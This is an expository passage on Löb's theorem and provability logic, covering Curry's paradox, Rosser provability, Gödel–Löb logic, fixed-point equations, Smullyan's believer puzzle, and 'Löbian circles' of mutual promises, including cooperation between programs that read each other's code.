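Löb adds that the argument never uses the word "not", which the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") needs. He suggests using the argument to test formal systems that have no sign for negation. A footnote credits the remark to the referee, who was Henkin. Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind, about properties, in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017), Löb and the philosopher Peter Geach, both in 1955, were the first to derive one from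 principles about truth alone, and Löb doesn't mention Curry. The logician Johan van Benthem, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Curry’s Paradox*, saw a "strange anti-parallel" between Gödel, who turned a known paradox about truth into a theorem about provability, and Löb, whose theorem came first and suggested the paradox.

The two arguments are similar enough to compare directly. Let TP mean "P is true", and suppose that a system proves TP ↔ P for every sentence P. This seems to be a minimal requirement for a theory of truth. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Let κ be a sentence equivalent to "if κ is true, then P".

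| Step | Truth | Provability |
|---|---|---|
| The constructed sentence | κ ↔ (Tκ → P) | λ ↔ (□λ → P) |
| What follows from its truth or provability | Tκ → (Tκ → P), because Tκ → κ | □λ → (□□λ → □P), by necessitation and distribution |
| Merging the two conditions | Tκ → P | □λ → □P, because □λ → □□λ |
| Removing the box from P | no box to remove | □λ → P, but only if ⊢ □P → P |
| Recovering the sentence | κ | λ |
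| Its truth or provability | Tκ | □λ |
| Conclusion | P | P |

The columns diverge in the second row. In the truth argument, "κ is true" implies κ, and therefore Tκ → P. But PA doesn't in general prove □λ → λ, so we can't derive λ in PA from the assumption that λ is provable. We can only derive that other statements are provable, so we reach □P where the truth argument reaches P.

Let P be "all numbers are prime", one of the encyclopedia's examples. The derivation in the truth column proves P. The one in the provability column stops at □λ → □P: if λ is provable, so is P. This is harmless because PA, if consistent, proves neither. To go further, one must first establish □P → P for the particular P. The corresponding conditional for truth, "if P is true, then P", holds for every sentence, so the paradox proves every sentence. If PA proved □P → P for every P, then by Löb's derivation it would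 prove everything, including 2 + 2 = 5.

Since the diagonal lemma provides a κ for any formula of arithmetic, the paradox also shows that no such formula can serve as T, unless PA is inconsistent. The usual response, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, is to apply the word "true" only to sentences of a lower-level language that doesn't contain that word. The schema then no longer covers κ, so we can't use it to get Tκ → κ.

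Priest, in Inference, objects that this treats two nearly identical arguments very differently. Those who follow Tarski say that some instances of TP ↔ P aren't true, whereas every instance of □P → P is true and some merely lack a proof. Priest would rather have both arguments fail at the same logical step, which he thinks could be either contraction or modus ponens. Contraction is the inference from "if Q, then if Q then R" to "if Q then R", and it merges the conditions in the third row of the table. Priest chooses to give up modus ponens. The logician Weber, replying in Inference, agrees that the arguments should be treated alike but objects to this choice, because Priest relies on a proof by induction that his systems contain every truth of arithmetic, and that proof uses modus ponens. Weber's objection is strong if Priest means to reject modus ponens everywhere. It is weaker if modus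 ponens fails only inside certain formal systems, but then it is hard to claim that those systems capture what mathematicians mean by "prove".

The informal notion of proof also seems to lead to paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the paradox arises even without the whole schema for T, as long as P follows from TP and TP is a theorem whenever P is. Both conditions seem to hold if we read T as "one can prove, by any correct means, that", since whatever is provable in this sense is true, and whatever we have just proved is provable. The argument in the truth column then works unchanged and again proves that all numbers are prime. Priest is right that "if P is provable, then P" sounds like a truism about the ordinary word, but a theory that contains all these truisms, along with necessitation and ordinary logic, proves everything. Provability in PA avoids the paradox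 because PA lacks most of these truisms.

### A proof through the second incompleteness theorem

Another proof of Löb's theorem takes a few lines, if one already has Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It applies that theorem to PA + ¬P, the system that results from adding ¬P to PA as an axiom. *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the argument. With one step spelled out, it runs as follows:

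1. Suppose ⊢ □P → P. The contrapositive is ⊢ ¬P → ¬□P.
2. PA + ¬P has ¬P as an axiom, so it proves ¬□P.
3. PA + ¬P is inconsistent exactly when PA proves P, and PA proves this equivalence. So ¬□P amounts to the statement that PA + ¬P is consistent.
4. PA + ¬P therefore proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent.
5. So adding ¬P to PA leads to a contradiction, which means that ⊢ P.

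Step 3 is easy to overlook. The box in ¬□P refers to proofs in PA, while the second incompleteness theorem is about what PA + ¬P proves concerning proofs in PA + ¬P. ¬□P is still equivalent to the consistency of PA + ¬P because, by ordinary logic, PA + ¬P proves ⊥ exactly when PA proves P.

Step 4 requires the second incompleteness theorem for PA + ¬P. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2019) states the theorem for every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, and PA + ¬P is such an extension unless PA proves P. One also has to derive the incompleteness theorem from a Gödel sentence, as Gödel did, because deriving it from Löb's theorem would make the argument circular.

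Suppose PA proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in PA, then it is true". Let T be PA with the negation of the conjecture added as an axiom. T proves that the conjecture is false, and therefore that PA does not prove it. If PA does not prove the conjecture, then adding its negation to PA leads to no contradiction, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is therefore inconsistent. This means the negation of the conjecture contradicts PA, so PA proves the conjecture.

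It may seem that this proof has managed without λ. But the second incompleteness theorem for PA + ¬P has its own Gödel sentence, G′, which is equivalent to its unprovability in PA + ¬P. A sentence Q is provable in PA + ¬P exactly when ¬P → Q is provable in PA, so

⊢ G′ ↔ ¬□(¬P → G′)

Let μ be the sentence ¬P → G′. Then μ is equivalent to ¬P → ¬□μ, which is the contrapositive of □μ → P. So ⊢ μ ↔ (□μ → P), the same equivalence that defines λ. The short proof therefore uses Löb's sentence indirectly, through the proof of the theorem it cites.

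The argument through PA + ¬P explains why the hypothesis is so demanding. If PA proves □P → P, then PA + ¬P proves its own consistency. Löb's derivation explains this less well, but it shows which rule each line needs and is more useful for replacing □ with another formula.

Nobody seems to know who found the short proof. In *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Koskensilta (2012) recalled always having associated it with Kreisel, as had the logician Torkel Franzén. Boolos credited a conversation with Saul Kripke, and Craig Smoryński wrote that the earliest discovery he knew of was Kripke's, in 1967. Smorynski (2012) replied to the list that he had not taken Kripke's side. He had rediscovered the proof at a conference in Kiel, probably in 1974, and Dana Scott told him that Kreisel had found it decades before, but Kreisel, when asked, denied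 ever having seen it.

### Which step fails when a condition is missing

Löb's derivation uses necessitation at lines 3 and 13, distribution at lines 4 and 5, and internal necessitation at line 7. All three conditions are necessary, since for each there is a formula that does not satisfy it and for which Löb's theorem is false.

We first consider necessitation, replacing "provable" with x ≠ x. PA then refutes every sentence □P. Distribution and internal necessitation hold trivially, because each is a conditional with a refutable antecedent. For the same reason, PA proves □P → P for every P. But it doesn't prove every P, so Löb's theorem fails for this predicate. The derivation breaks at line 13, because PA proves λ but refutes □λ.

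To show that distribution is needed, Kurahashi gives an example devised by Andrzej Mostowski. Let □P mean that P has a proof which is not also a proof of ⊥. If PA is consistent, this holds of the same sentences as ordinary provability, and it satisfies the other two conditions. But □⊥ would require a proof of ⊥ that is not a proof of ⊥, so PA proves ¬□⊥, and therefore □⊥ → ⊥. If Löb's theorem held for this □, PA would prove ⊥. Solomon Feferman's example lacks only internal necessitation. It uses an unusual definition of "axiom" that picks out the right axioms but lets PA prove its own consistency, as expressed with that definition. The resulting formula for provability doesn't have the form "some number passes a mechanical test", so Löb's argument for internal necessitation doesn't apply to it, and line 7 fails.

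Rosser's formula is the best-known case. Write □ᴿP for "P has a proof, and no proof of ¬P has a smaller code". Suppose PA refutes P, and let n be the code of a proof of ¬P. If PA is consistent, none of the numbers up to n codes a proof of P, and PA can confirm this by checking them one at a time. Any proof of P would therefore have a code larger than n, so a proof of ¬P would precede it. PA has thus shown that P has no proof of Rosser's kind:

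if ⊢ ¬P, then ⊢ ¬□ᴿP

PA proves ¬□ᴿ(2 + 2 = 5), so it also proves □ᴿ(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem therefore holds for □ᴿ, but the conclusion, that PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, is false.

To find where the derivation breaks down, let P be ⊥, so that λ is equivalent to ¬□ᴿλ. If line 8 held, PA would prove □ᴿλ → □ᴿ⊥. Since PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, it would also prove ¬□ᴿλ and hence λ. Rosser's formula satisfies necessitation, so PA would then prove □ᴿλ, a contradiction. Line 8 therefore fails, which means that distribution or internal necessitation must fail for Rosser's formula.

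There is a good reason to doubt that distribution holds for Rosser's formula, and *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) asks its readers to find it. From proofs of P → Q and P we can still assemble a proof of Q. But Rosser's formula also requires that no proof of ¬Q come earlier, and this doesn't follow from the absence of a proof of ¬P before the proof of P. If PA is consistent, there is no proof of ¬Q at all, but we can't assume that consistency when reasoning inside PA. Internal necessitation faces a similar obstacle. If □ᴿP holds, a finite check confirms it, so □ᴿP has an ordinary proof, but it doesn't follow that this proof comes before every proof of ¬□ᴿP.

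Which conditions fail depends on the version of Rosser's formula. The formula compares the codes of proofs, and there is more than one way to define "is the code of a proof of", each giving a different version. Kurahashi's survey includes versions that satisfy distribution, others that satisfy internal necessitation, and others that satisfy neither. None satisfies both, because Löb's theorem would then hold for it.

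The older conditions of Hilbert and Bernays don't suffice either. Instead of distribution, they have only the rule that if ⊢ P → Q, then ⊢ □P → □Q. This rule gets from line 2 to line 4, but it doesn't give line 5, where the conditional □λ → P is inside a box and isn't known to be a theorem. Kurahashi constructed Rosser formulas that satisfy all the Hilbert–Bernays conditions even though PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) proves that neither the Hilbert–Bernays set of conditions nor Löb's implies the other.

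Dick de Jongh showed that any formula satisfying the sentence form of Löb's theorem and the other two conditions also satisfies internal necessitation. Let Q be P ∧ □P. If Q is provable, so is P, and therefore ⊢ P → (□Q → Q). Necessitation and distribution then give ⊢ □P → □(□Q → Q), and the sentence form for Q gives ⊢ □P → □Q. Since Q includes □P, we get ⊢ □P → □□P.

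## Why a statement can follow from its own provability

To prove P by Löb's theorem, one begins by assuming that P has a proof. This can look circular, because an argument that assumes its own success normally establishes nothing. But that objection confuses the search for a proof with the resulting proof.

### What the finished proof contains

The assumption □P is used only to prove the conditional □P → P. This conditional doesn't state that P is provable, just as "if it rains, the match is off" doesn't state that it will rain. Löb's derivation then extends the proof of the conditional to a proof of P. The result is an ordinary PA-proof, a finite list in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Someone who had never heard of Löb could check it without assuming P or □P.

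The proof does contain one statement about provability, □λ, but only after it has derived the auxiliary sentence λ. By then the lines that prove λ are complete, and PA can check them. P then follows from λ, □λ and the theorem λ → (□λ → P) by two uses of modus ponens. The proof of P therefore relies only on a completed part of itself.

Löb's rule, which infers P from □P → P, is different from arguing "P because P". PA proves P → P for every sentence P, including 2 + 2 = 5, so a rule that inferred P from P → P would prove everything. But PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P, so if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove this conditional for 2 + 2 = 5. Löb's rule therefore adds no theorems to PA. It only shows that certain sentences have proofs we might not have thought to look for.

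This reasoning assumes that PA is reliable, but no more than any other proof in PA does. An argument in PA for PA's own reliability, however, would not be a good reason to trust PA. The logician Raymond Smullyan points out in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) that an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. He compares relying on a system's proof of its own consistency to believing that a man is truthful because he claims to be.

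### Gödel–Löb logic

To see why the theorem holds, it helps to forget most of arithmetic. Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, keeps only the box, the logical connectives, ⊥, and letters p, q, … that stand for arbitrary sentences. It has three kinds of axiom:

- every tautology of ordinary logic;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A.

The rules of the provability logic GL are modus ponens and necessitation. Its axioms include distribution and the sentence form of Löb's theorem. Internal necessitation doesn't need its own axiom because it can be derived from the others by de Jongh's argument.

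GL is sound for PA. If we replace each letter in a GL-proof with a sentence of arithmetic and read each box as "PA proves", the axioms become theorems of PA. Both rules lead from theorems of PA to theorems of PA, so the last line is a theorem of PA. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves every formula that becomes a theorem of PA whatever sentences replace its letters. GL therefore contains every general law about provability that PA proves and that the box and the connectives can express.

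Solovay's result is useful even when GL doesn't prove a formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, GL doesn't prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there must be a sentence p of arithmetic for which PA doesn't prove this formula. PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence, because a proof either way would give a proof of □p or of □¬p. A computer can also decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, which no program can do for PA.

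### Checking a sentence level by level

Many of the sentences that matter here, such as ¬□⊥, contain no letters, only ⊥, boxes and connectives. There is a method for these sentences that requires only a small table.

Imagine levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence may hold at some levels and fail at others, according to these rules:

- ⊥ fails at every level.
- The connectives work as usual within each level. For example, ¬P holds at a level when P fails there.
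- □P holds at level n when P holds at every level below n.

There are no levels below 0, so every sentence of the form □P holds at level 0, whatever P is.

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |

PA proves a sentence of this kind exactly when it holds at every level. ¬□⊥ fails at level 0, so PA doesn't prove it, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The first and third rows of the table are identical, so PA proves □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥. The sentence form of Löb's theorem already gave us the left-to-right direction.

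Every provable sentence holds at every level. Tautologies do, and modus ponens never leads from sentences that hold at every level to one that doesn't. If P → Q and P both hold at all levels below n, then so does Q, so the distribution axiom holds at every level. If P holds at every level, then so does □P, so necessitation also preserves this property. The remaining case is Löb's axiom, which needs a separate argument.

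The other direction depends on a theorem that Krister Segerberg proved in 1971. The theorem uses branching diagrams of "possible worlds", in which □P holds at a world when P holds at every world further along the branches from it. GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every such finite diagram. We can rank each world by the length of the longest path leading away from it. If a sentence has no letters, its value at a world depends only on the world's rank, and these ranks are the levels. The levels are not enough for formulas with letters, because a letter can have different values at two worlds of the same rank.

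The check is also finite. If the boxes in a sentence are nested at most k deep, its value stays the same from level k onwards, so checking levels 0 to k is enough.

If PA is sound, each sentence settles on its actual truth value. If P holds at every level, PA proves P, so □P is true, and □P also holds at every level. If P fails at some level, PA doesn't prove P, so □P is false, and □P fails at every level above that one. Connectives preserve this agreement between settled value and truth value. For instance, the consistency sentence ¬□⊥ settles on "true".

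The low levels are best understood as situations that PA can't exclude. At level 0, □⊥ holds, as if PA were inconsistent. At level 1, □⊥ fails but □□⊥ holds, as if PA were consistent but proved that it wasn't. If PA is sound, neither situation is real, but PA doesn't prove this, so its theorems must hold in both. The axiom of PA+1 excludes level 0, and PA+2 excludes levels 0 and 1.

### Löb's theorem as induction

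Suppose that □P → P holds at every level. At level 0, □P holds automatically, so P holds there. At level 1, □P holds because P holds at level 0, so P holds at level 1. P now holds at both levels below 2, so □P holds at level 2, and therefore P does too. Repeating this step shows that P holds at every level, which is Löb's theorem for sentences without letters. If we assume □P → P only at the levels below some n, the same steps show that P holds at those levels, so □P holds at n, which verifies Löb's axiom.

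The argument has the same form as strong induction, which proves a claim for every number by showing that it holds for n whenever it holds for all smaller numbers. Assuming the claim for smaller numbers while proving it for n is not circular, because there is a smallest number to start from. Similarly, the conditional □P → P lets us infer P at each level from P at all lower levels. With P → P, we can infer P at a level only from P at that same level, so the conditional holds everywhere even if P fails everywhere.

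The argument works only because there is a lowest level. If the levels went down forever, through −1, −2 and so on, P could fail at every level. □P would then fail at each level because P fails lower down, and □P → P would hold everywhere because its first half is always false. Löb's theorem would be false in such a structure. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's axiom is valid on a diagram of possible worlds exactly when the relation between worlds is transitive and no path from a world goes on forever.

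The theorem even permits circular proofs, in a precise sense. Let K4 be the logic that has □A → □□A as an axiom instead of Löb's. Its proofs can be written as trees that replace each goal with simpler goals until only trivial ones are left. Suppose that a branch may also stop when it returns to a goal it has already passed. Shamkanov proved in 2014 that the circular proofs of K4 establish exactly the theorems of GL, even though the new rule seems to allow exactly the mistake that people suspect in Löb's theorem.

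Löb's axiom has a circular proof, which starts from the goal of deriving □p from □(□p → p). The rule for boxes reduces this to deriving p, with □p → p now available without its box. Given that conditional, it is enough to derive □p from □(□p → p), which is the original goal. An ordinary K4-proof cannot finish by returning to an earlier goal, but a circular proof may stop there. The loop is harmless because it uses the rule for boxes, and each use of that rule moves the question to a lower level. The other rules only take formulas apart, so every loop must use the rule for boxes.

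### Equations for unknown sentences

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that satisfy equations such as p ↔ □p, and the level method solves these equations. At each level, the values of p at lower levels determine the value of □p, and the equation then gives the value of p.

| Equation | Value of | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | □p | true | true | true | true |
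| | p | true | true | true | true |
| p ↔ ¬□p | □p | true | false | false | false |
| | p | false | true | true | true |

The first equation is Henkin's. Its solution holds at every level, so the solution is a theorem. The second is Gödel's, and its solution has the same values as ¬□⊥. Every sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability is therefore provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

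*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a further example, a sentence p equivalent to the provability of its own negation, p ↔ □¬p. At level 0, □¬p is true, so p is true. At every later level, □¬p is false because ¬p is false at level 0, so p is false. These are the truth values of □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, so p is equivalent to □⊥. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes p.

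Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general result in 1975. Let F(p) be a formula of GL in which p occurs only inside boxes. Then there is a formula B that doesn't contain p, and has no letters that aren't already in F(p), such that

GL ⊢ B ↔ F(B)

Any other solution is provably equivalent to B. For Gödel's equation, the theorem gives the solution ¬□⊥, which refers to the provability of an absurdity but not to itself. In this sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, self-reference is not really necessary.

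The level method works because p occurs only inside boxes. The value of F(p) at level n then depends only on the values of p at lower levels, so the equation determines p at each level in turn. When p occurs outside a box, the equation may have more than one solution or none. For example, every sentence solves p ↔ p, and no sentence solves p ↔ ¬p if PA is consistent.

F(p) may contain other letters. Ann's promise to sign if her signing is provable and E is true was the equation C ↔ (□C ∧ E). Its solution is □E ∧ E. Substituting this for C turns the right-hand side into □(□E ∧ E) ∧ E. The box distributes over "and", so □(□E ∧ E) is equivalent to □□E ∧ □E, which is equivalent to □E by internal necessitation. The right-hand side is therefore equivalent to □E ∧ E. This agrees with the earlier finding that, if PA is sound, Ann signs exactly when PA proves E.

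The proof that there is only one solution uses Löb's theorem. Suppose that ⊢ S ↔ F(S) and ⊢ S′ ↔ F(S′).

1. ⊢ □(S ↔ S′) → (F(S) ↔ F(S′)). If PA proves S and S′ equivalent, each can replace the other inside a box, and they occur nowhere else.
2. ⊢ □(S ↔ S′) → (S ↔ S′), from line 1 and the two equations.
3. ⊢ S ↔ S′, by Löb's theorem.

Line 2 is the provability-conditional "if PA proves that the solutions agree, then they agree". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they agree. S and S′ can be any sentences of arithmetic here, not only those built from boxes and connectives. Barasz and colleagues rely on this more general form of uniqueness because the sentences they study describe what computer programs do.

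### Why "no" is not a second solution

Ann's sentence in the original contract puzzle satisfies ⊢ A ↔ □□A, because Ben's sentence is □A. The right-hand side holds at level 0, so A does, and by the same steps as before A holds at every level. Ann signs, and so does Ben. (Promises with separate equations for each person work in much the same way.)

Yet it seemed possible that neither of them signs. If A is false and unprovable, and PA is sound, then □□A is also false. Both sides of the equation are then false, so Ann has kept her promise.

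The supposition only makes the equation true, whereas the diagonal lemma gives an equation that PA proves. If A is 0=1, which is false and unprovable, the equation becomes ⊥ ↔ □□⊥. This is true if PA is sound, but it is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which fails at levels 0 and 1, so PA doesn't prove it. Therefore 0=1 is not a solution, and by uniqueness neither is any other sentence that PA doesn't prove.

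If all we know about Ann is that her behaviour matches her promise, we can't conclude that she signs, because someone who never signs anything also matches it as long as there is no proof that they sign. To conclude that she signs, we also need PA to prove the link between her signing and the existence of a proof that she signs. A sentence obtained from the diagonal lemma meets this requirement by construction. The requirement is a strong assumption about a person, but more plausible for a computer program whose source code can be inspected.

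Löb's theorem does not favour signing over not signing. Suppose Ann promises to sign unless it is provable that she won't. Her sentence A then satisfies A ↔ ¬□¬A. Let N be ¬A, "Ann does not sign". Then N ↔ □N, which is Henkin's equation, so PA proves N and Ann doesn't sign. Both versions of the promise seem to leave both outcomes open, but in each case the outcome is the one Ann made conditional on a proof. Barasz and colleagues make this point about their programs, saying that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between cooperating and refusing.

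### Finding a proof and showing that there is none

The criterion has this effect because PA can prove that a statement has a proof whenever it does, by necessitation, but if PA is consistent, it can't prove that any statement lacks one, by the second incompleteness theorem. In the tables, every □P holds at level 0, so every ¬□P fails there.

A story in Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* illustrates this asymmetry, although he uses it to explain a related notion. You are immortal, in a universe with infinitely many numbered banks, and someone gives you a cheque marked "payable at some bank". If the cheque is good, you will discover this after finitely many visits, but if it is bad, no number of refusals will establish that, because there are always more banks to try.

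The comparison understates PA's difficulty. You might discover that the cheque is worthless in another way, such as by learning that its writer has no money anywhere. Likewise, we can tell from outside PA that a sound PA has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, but PA can't use this reasoning about itself.

A promise that depends on the absence of a proof can therefore leave PA unable to settle what happens. If Ann promises to sign exactly when PA has no proof that she signs, the sentence "Ann signs" satisfies Gödel's equation. If PA is consistent, she signs, but PA doesn't prove that she does.

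### Smullyan's reasoner

Smullyan also turns Löb's theorem into a story about belief. A man with rheumatism is considering a visit to an island whose baths are said to help. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, and that it will work if he believes it will. The man trusts his doctor, but he has no evidence that the cure will work or that he will ever believe it will. Everyone on the island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. One islander says to him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

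The man reasons as follows. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. I will then believe what he told me, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will conclude that the cure will work. According to my doctor, it will then work. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

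This is Löb's derivation with "I believe" in place of "PA proves" and the islander's remark in place of λ. The man must be what Smullyan calls a reasoner of type 4. He believes every tautology and everything that follows from his beliefs by modus ponens. Whenever he believes something, he also believes that he believes it. He knows that he reasons in these ways. These requirements are the derivability conditions applied to belief.

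The islanders don't have to be knights and knaves, as long as the man thinks they are. The argument also doesn't show that the doctor is right. If the doctor is wrong, the man still comes to believe in the cure by reasoning correctly from a false premise. Löb's theorem for PA has the same limit, since it shows that PA proves P, but concluding that P is true requires assuming that PA is sound.

Real people don't draw every consequence of what they believe, and Smullyan makes one of his later reasoners immortal to give him time to do so. Someone who hears the doctor's advice may follow every step above and still have doubts, because people don't form beliefs only by deduction. The doctor's conditional is also causal, since the patient's confidence helps him recover. When PA proves □P → P, the proof of P doesn't cause P to be true.

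People also trust their own judgement in a way that a type 4 reasoner can't. A type 4 reasoner who accepted "if I believe it, it's true" about every proposition would, given suitable islanders, come to believe every proposition. If he is consistent and hears an islander say "You will never believe that I'm a knight", he can't then believe in his own consistency. Most people do believe they are consistent, though they may well be mistaken.

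Knowledge is even less like provability. Logics of knowledge usually have □A → A as an axiom, since nobody can know a falsehood. Adding this axiom to GL produces a contradiction, because □⊥ → ⊥ is one of its instances, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of ⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it misguided to combine the two notions in a single modal system.

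## Statements that depend on each other's provability

Ann's promise leads from a proof that Ben signs to Ann's signature, and Ben's promise leads from a proof that Ann signs to his. If PA proves both promises, it also proves that both people sign. For any sentences A and B:

if ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A, then ⊢ A ∧ B

Barasz and colleagues call this arrangement a "Löbian circle". We can't use either conditional until we have a proof of A or of B. We start with neither, but Löb's theorem lets us prove both.

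So Ann and Ben both sign. The last section reached the same answer by taking B to be the sentence □A, which made Ben's promise trivially provable. Here A and B can be any two sentences for which PA proves the "if" half of each promise, so Ann may also sign for other reasons, such as being paid. If she also keeps the "only if" half, signing only when PA proves that Ben signs, and PA is sound, then she never signs alone.

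### Two proofs

The shorter proof treats "Ann and Ben both sign" as a single statement.

1. ⊢ □A → B, by hypothesis.
2. ⊢ □B → A, by hypothesis.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a box splits over "and".
4. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
5. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ A ∧ B, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives this argument for two programs that read each other's code, and it is applied here to the contract. Suppose there is a proof that both sign. Then there is a proof that Ben signs, so Ann signs, and a proof that Ann signs, so Ben signs. Therefore, if it is provable that both sign, both do. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so Löb's theorem applies.

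We can also apply Löb's theorem to Ann's sentence alone.

1. ⊢ □A → B, by hypothesis.
2. ⊢ □(□A → B), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. ⊢ □□A → □B, from line 2 by distribution.
4. ⊢ □A → □□A, by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □A → □B, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □B → A, by hypothesis.
7. ⊢ □A → A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ⊢ A, from line 7 by Löb's theorem.
9. ⊢ □A, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. ⊢ B, from lines 1 and 9.

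This version proves A first and derives B from it, but we could also have started with B. Line 7 shows that the two promises together amount to a promise by Ann about herself, that she will sign if it is provable that she will. Ben's promise is needed only for the step from □A to □B.

Line 2 also shows that PA must be able to prove that Ben will sign if there is a proof that Ann signs. It isn't enough for this promise to be true, because Ann's conclusion depends on a proof about Ben, and that proof has to use his promise. The requirement is harder to see in the shorter proof, which never puts a promise inside a box, but it still applies because the derivation of Löb's theorem applies necessitation to a line that depends on the hypothesis.

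### What Ann and Ben have to know

PA has no axioms about contracts, so to apply the theorem to two people, we can add sentences for "Ann signs" and "Ben signs" to its language and let T be PA with the two promises as extra axioms. "Provable" in the promises means provable in T, and the diagonal construction lets the axioms of T refer to T itself. The derivability conditions hold for T as they do for PA, so T proves that both sign. If Ann and Ben keep their word, the new axioms are true, and both sign.

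The promises must therefore be public. If Ben makes his promise privately, nobody else can use it as an axiom, and there may be no proof that either person signs, even if both are sincere. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies and staff, attach the inspection records to a joint document, and sign it. The document states that both will cooperate, but it can't enforce this. It works only because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it can tell that the other will. In the arithmetical version, the policies are the two conditionals, and the records make them available as premises.

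Like Smullyan's story about the cure, this describes ideal reasoners. *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* retells the theorem as a story about an indirect party invitation and warns that such an argument is not a theorem about real people.

### Circles of three or more

Suppose Cara joins the contract. Ann will sign if it is provable that Ben will, Ben if it is provable that Cara will, and Cara if it is provable that Ann will:

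⊢ □B → A, ⊢ □C → B, ⊢ □A → C

A proof of A ∧ B ∧ C gives a proof of each part, and each part's provability yields one of the signatures:

1. ⊢ □(A ∧ B ∧ C) → (□A ∧ □B ∧ □C), by splitting the box.
2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B ∧ □C) → (C ∧ A ∧ B), from the three promises.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B ∧ C) → (A ∧ B ∧ C), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A ∧ B ∧ C, by Löb's theorem.

We can also start from Ann's sentence. Boxing Cara's promise and using internal necessitation gives ⊢ □A → □C, as in line 5 of the longer proof above. Ben's promise gives ⊢ □C → □B in the same way, and Ann's promise is ⊢ □B → A. Together these give ⊢ □A → A, so PA proves A by Löb's theorem. It then proves □A and hence C, then □C and hence B.

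The same result holds for n statements. If ⊢ □A₂ → A₁, ⊢ □A₃ → A₂, and so on, up to ⊢ □A₁ → Aₙ, then PA proves all of A₁, …, Aₙ.

The proof through the conjunction also works for arrangements other than circles. Suppose each of twenty people promises to sign if it is provable that all the others will. A proof that just one person will sign doesn't trigger any of these promises, so we can't pass from □A₁ to □A₂ and so on. But a proof that all twenty will sign meets each person's condition, so line 3 still holds. It also holds if some people require only a proof that at least half of the others will sign, since this follows from everyone signing. In general, the proof works whenever each person's condition is the provability of something that follows from "everyone signs".

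### One box is enough

Now suppose that Ann signs once Ben has signed. Her promise is then B → A, which does not involve provability. Ben still signs if it is provable that Ann will.

1. ⊢ □A → B, by hypothesis.
2. ⊢ B → A, by hypothesis.
3. ⊢ □A → A, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A, by Löb's theorem.
5. ⊢ □A, by necessitation.
6. ⊢ B, from lines 1 and 5.

This proof is shorter than the proof for two boxes that starts from Ann's sentence, because we don't need to turn □A into □B. In a circle of any length, one boxed link is enough if the others are plain implications. Among a hundred people, ninety-nine can wait for the next person's signature if the remaining one acts on a proof.

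We can see why a single box is enough by using the levels from the last section, where □A holds at a level when A holds at every lower level. With the two promises above, A at level n follows from B at level n, which follows from A at the levels below n. Tracing A back through B therefore moves down at least one level each time, until level 0, where □A holds automatically because there are no lower levels.

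### Circles that prove nothing

The argument fails if we remove the last box. Suppose that Ann signs if Ben does and Ben signs if Ann does, so ⊢ A → B and ⊢ B → A. This means only that A and B are provably equivalent. They could both be 2 + 2 = 4 or both be 2 + 2 = 5. Ann and Ben could therefore both keep their promises without ever signing.

A different use of the box makes even this kind of caution workable. Suppose Ann signs if it is *provable* that her signing implies Ben's, and Ben makes the corresponding promise:

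⊢ □(A → B) → A, ⊢ □(B → A) → B

A proof of A ∧ B easily extends to proofs of A → B and B → A, in which case each person signs. So ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem PA proves that both sign. Critch and colleagues studied programs of this kind, which seem to face a stand-off because each will cooperate if the other does. They proved that two copies of such a program cooperate when the limit on proof length is large enough.

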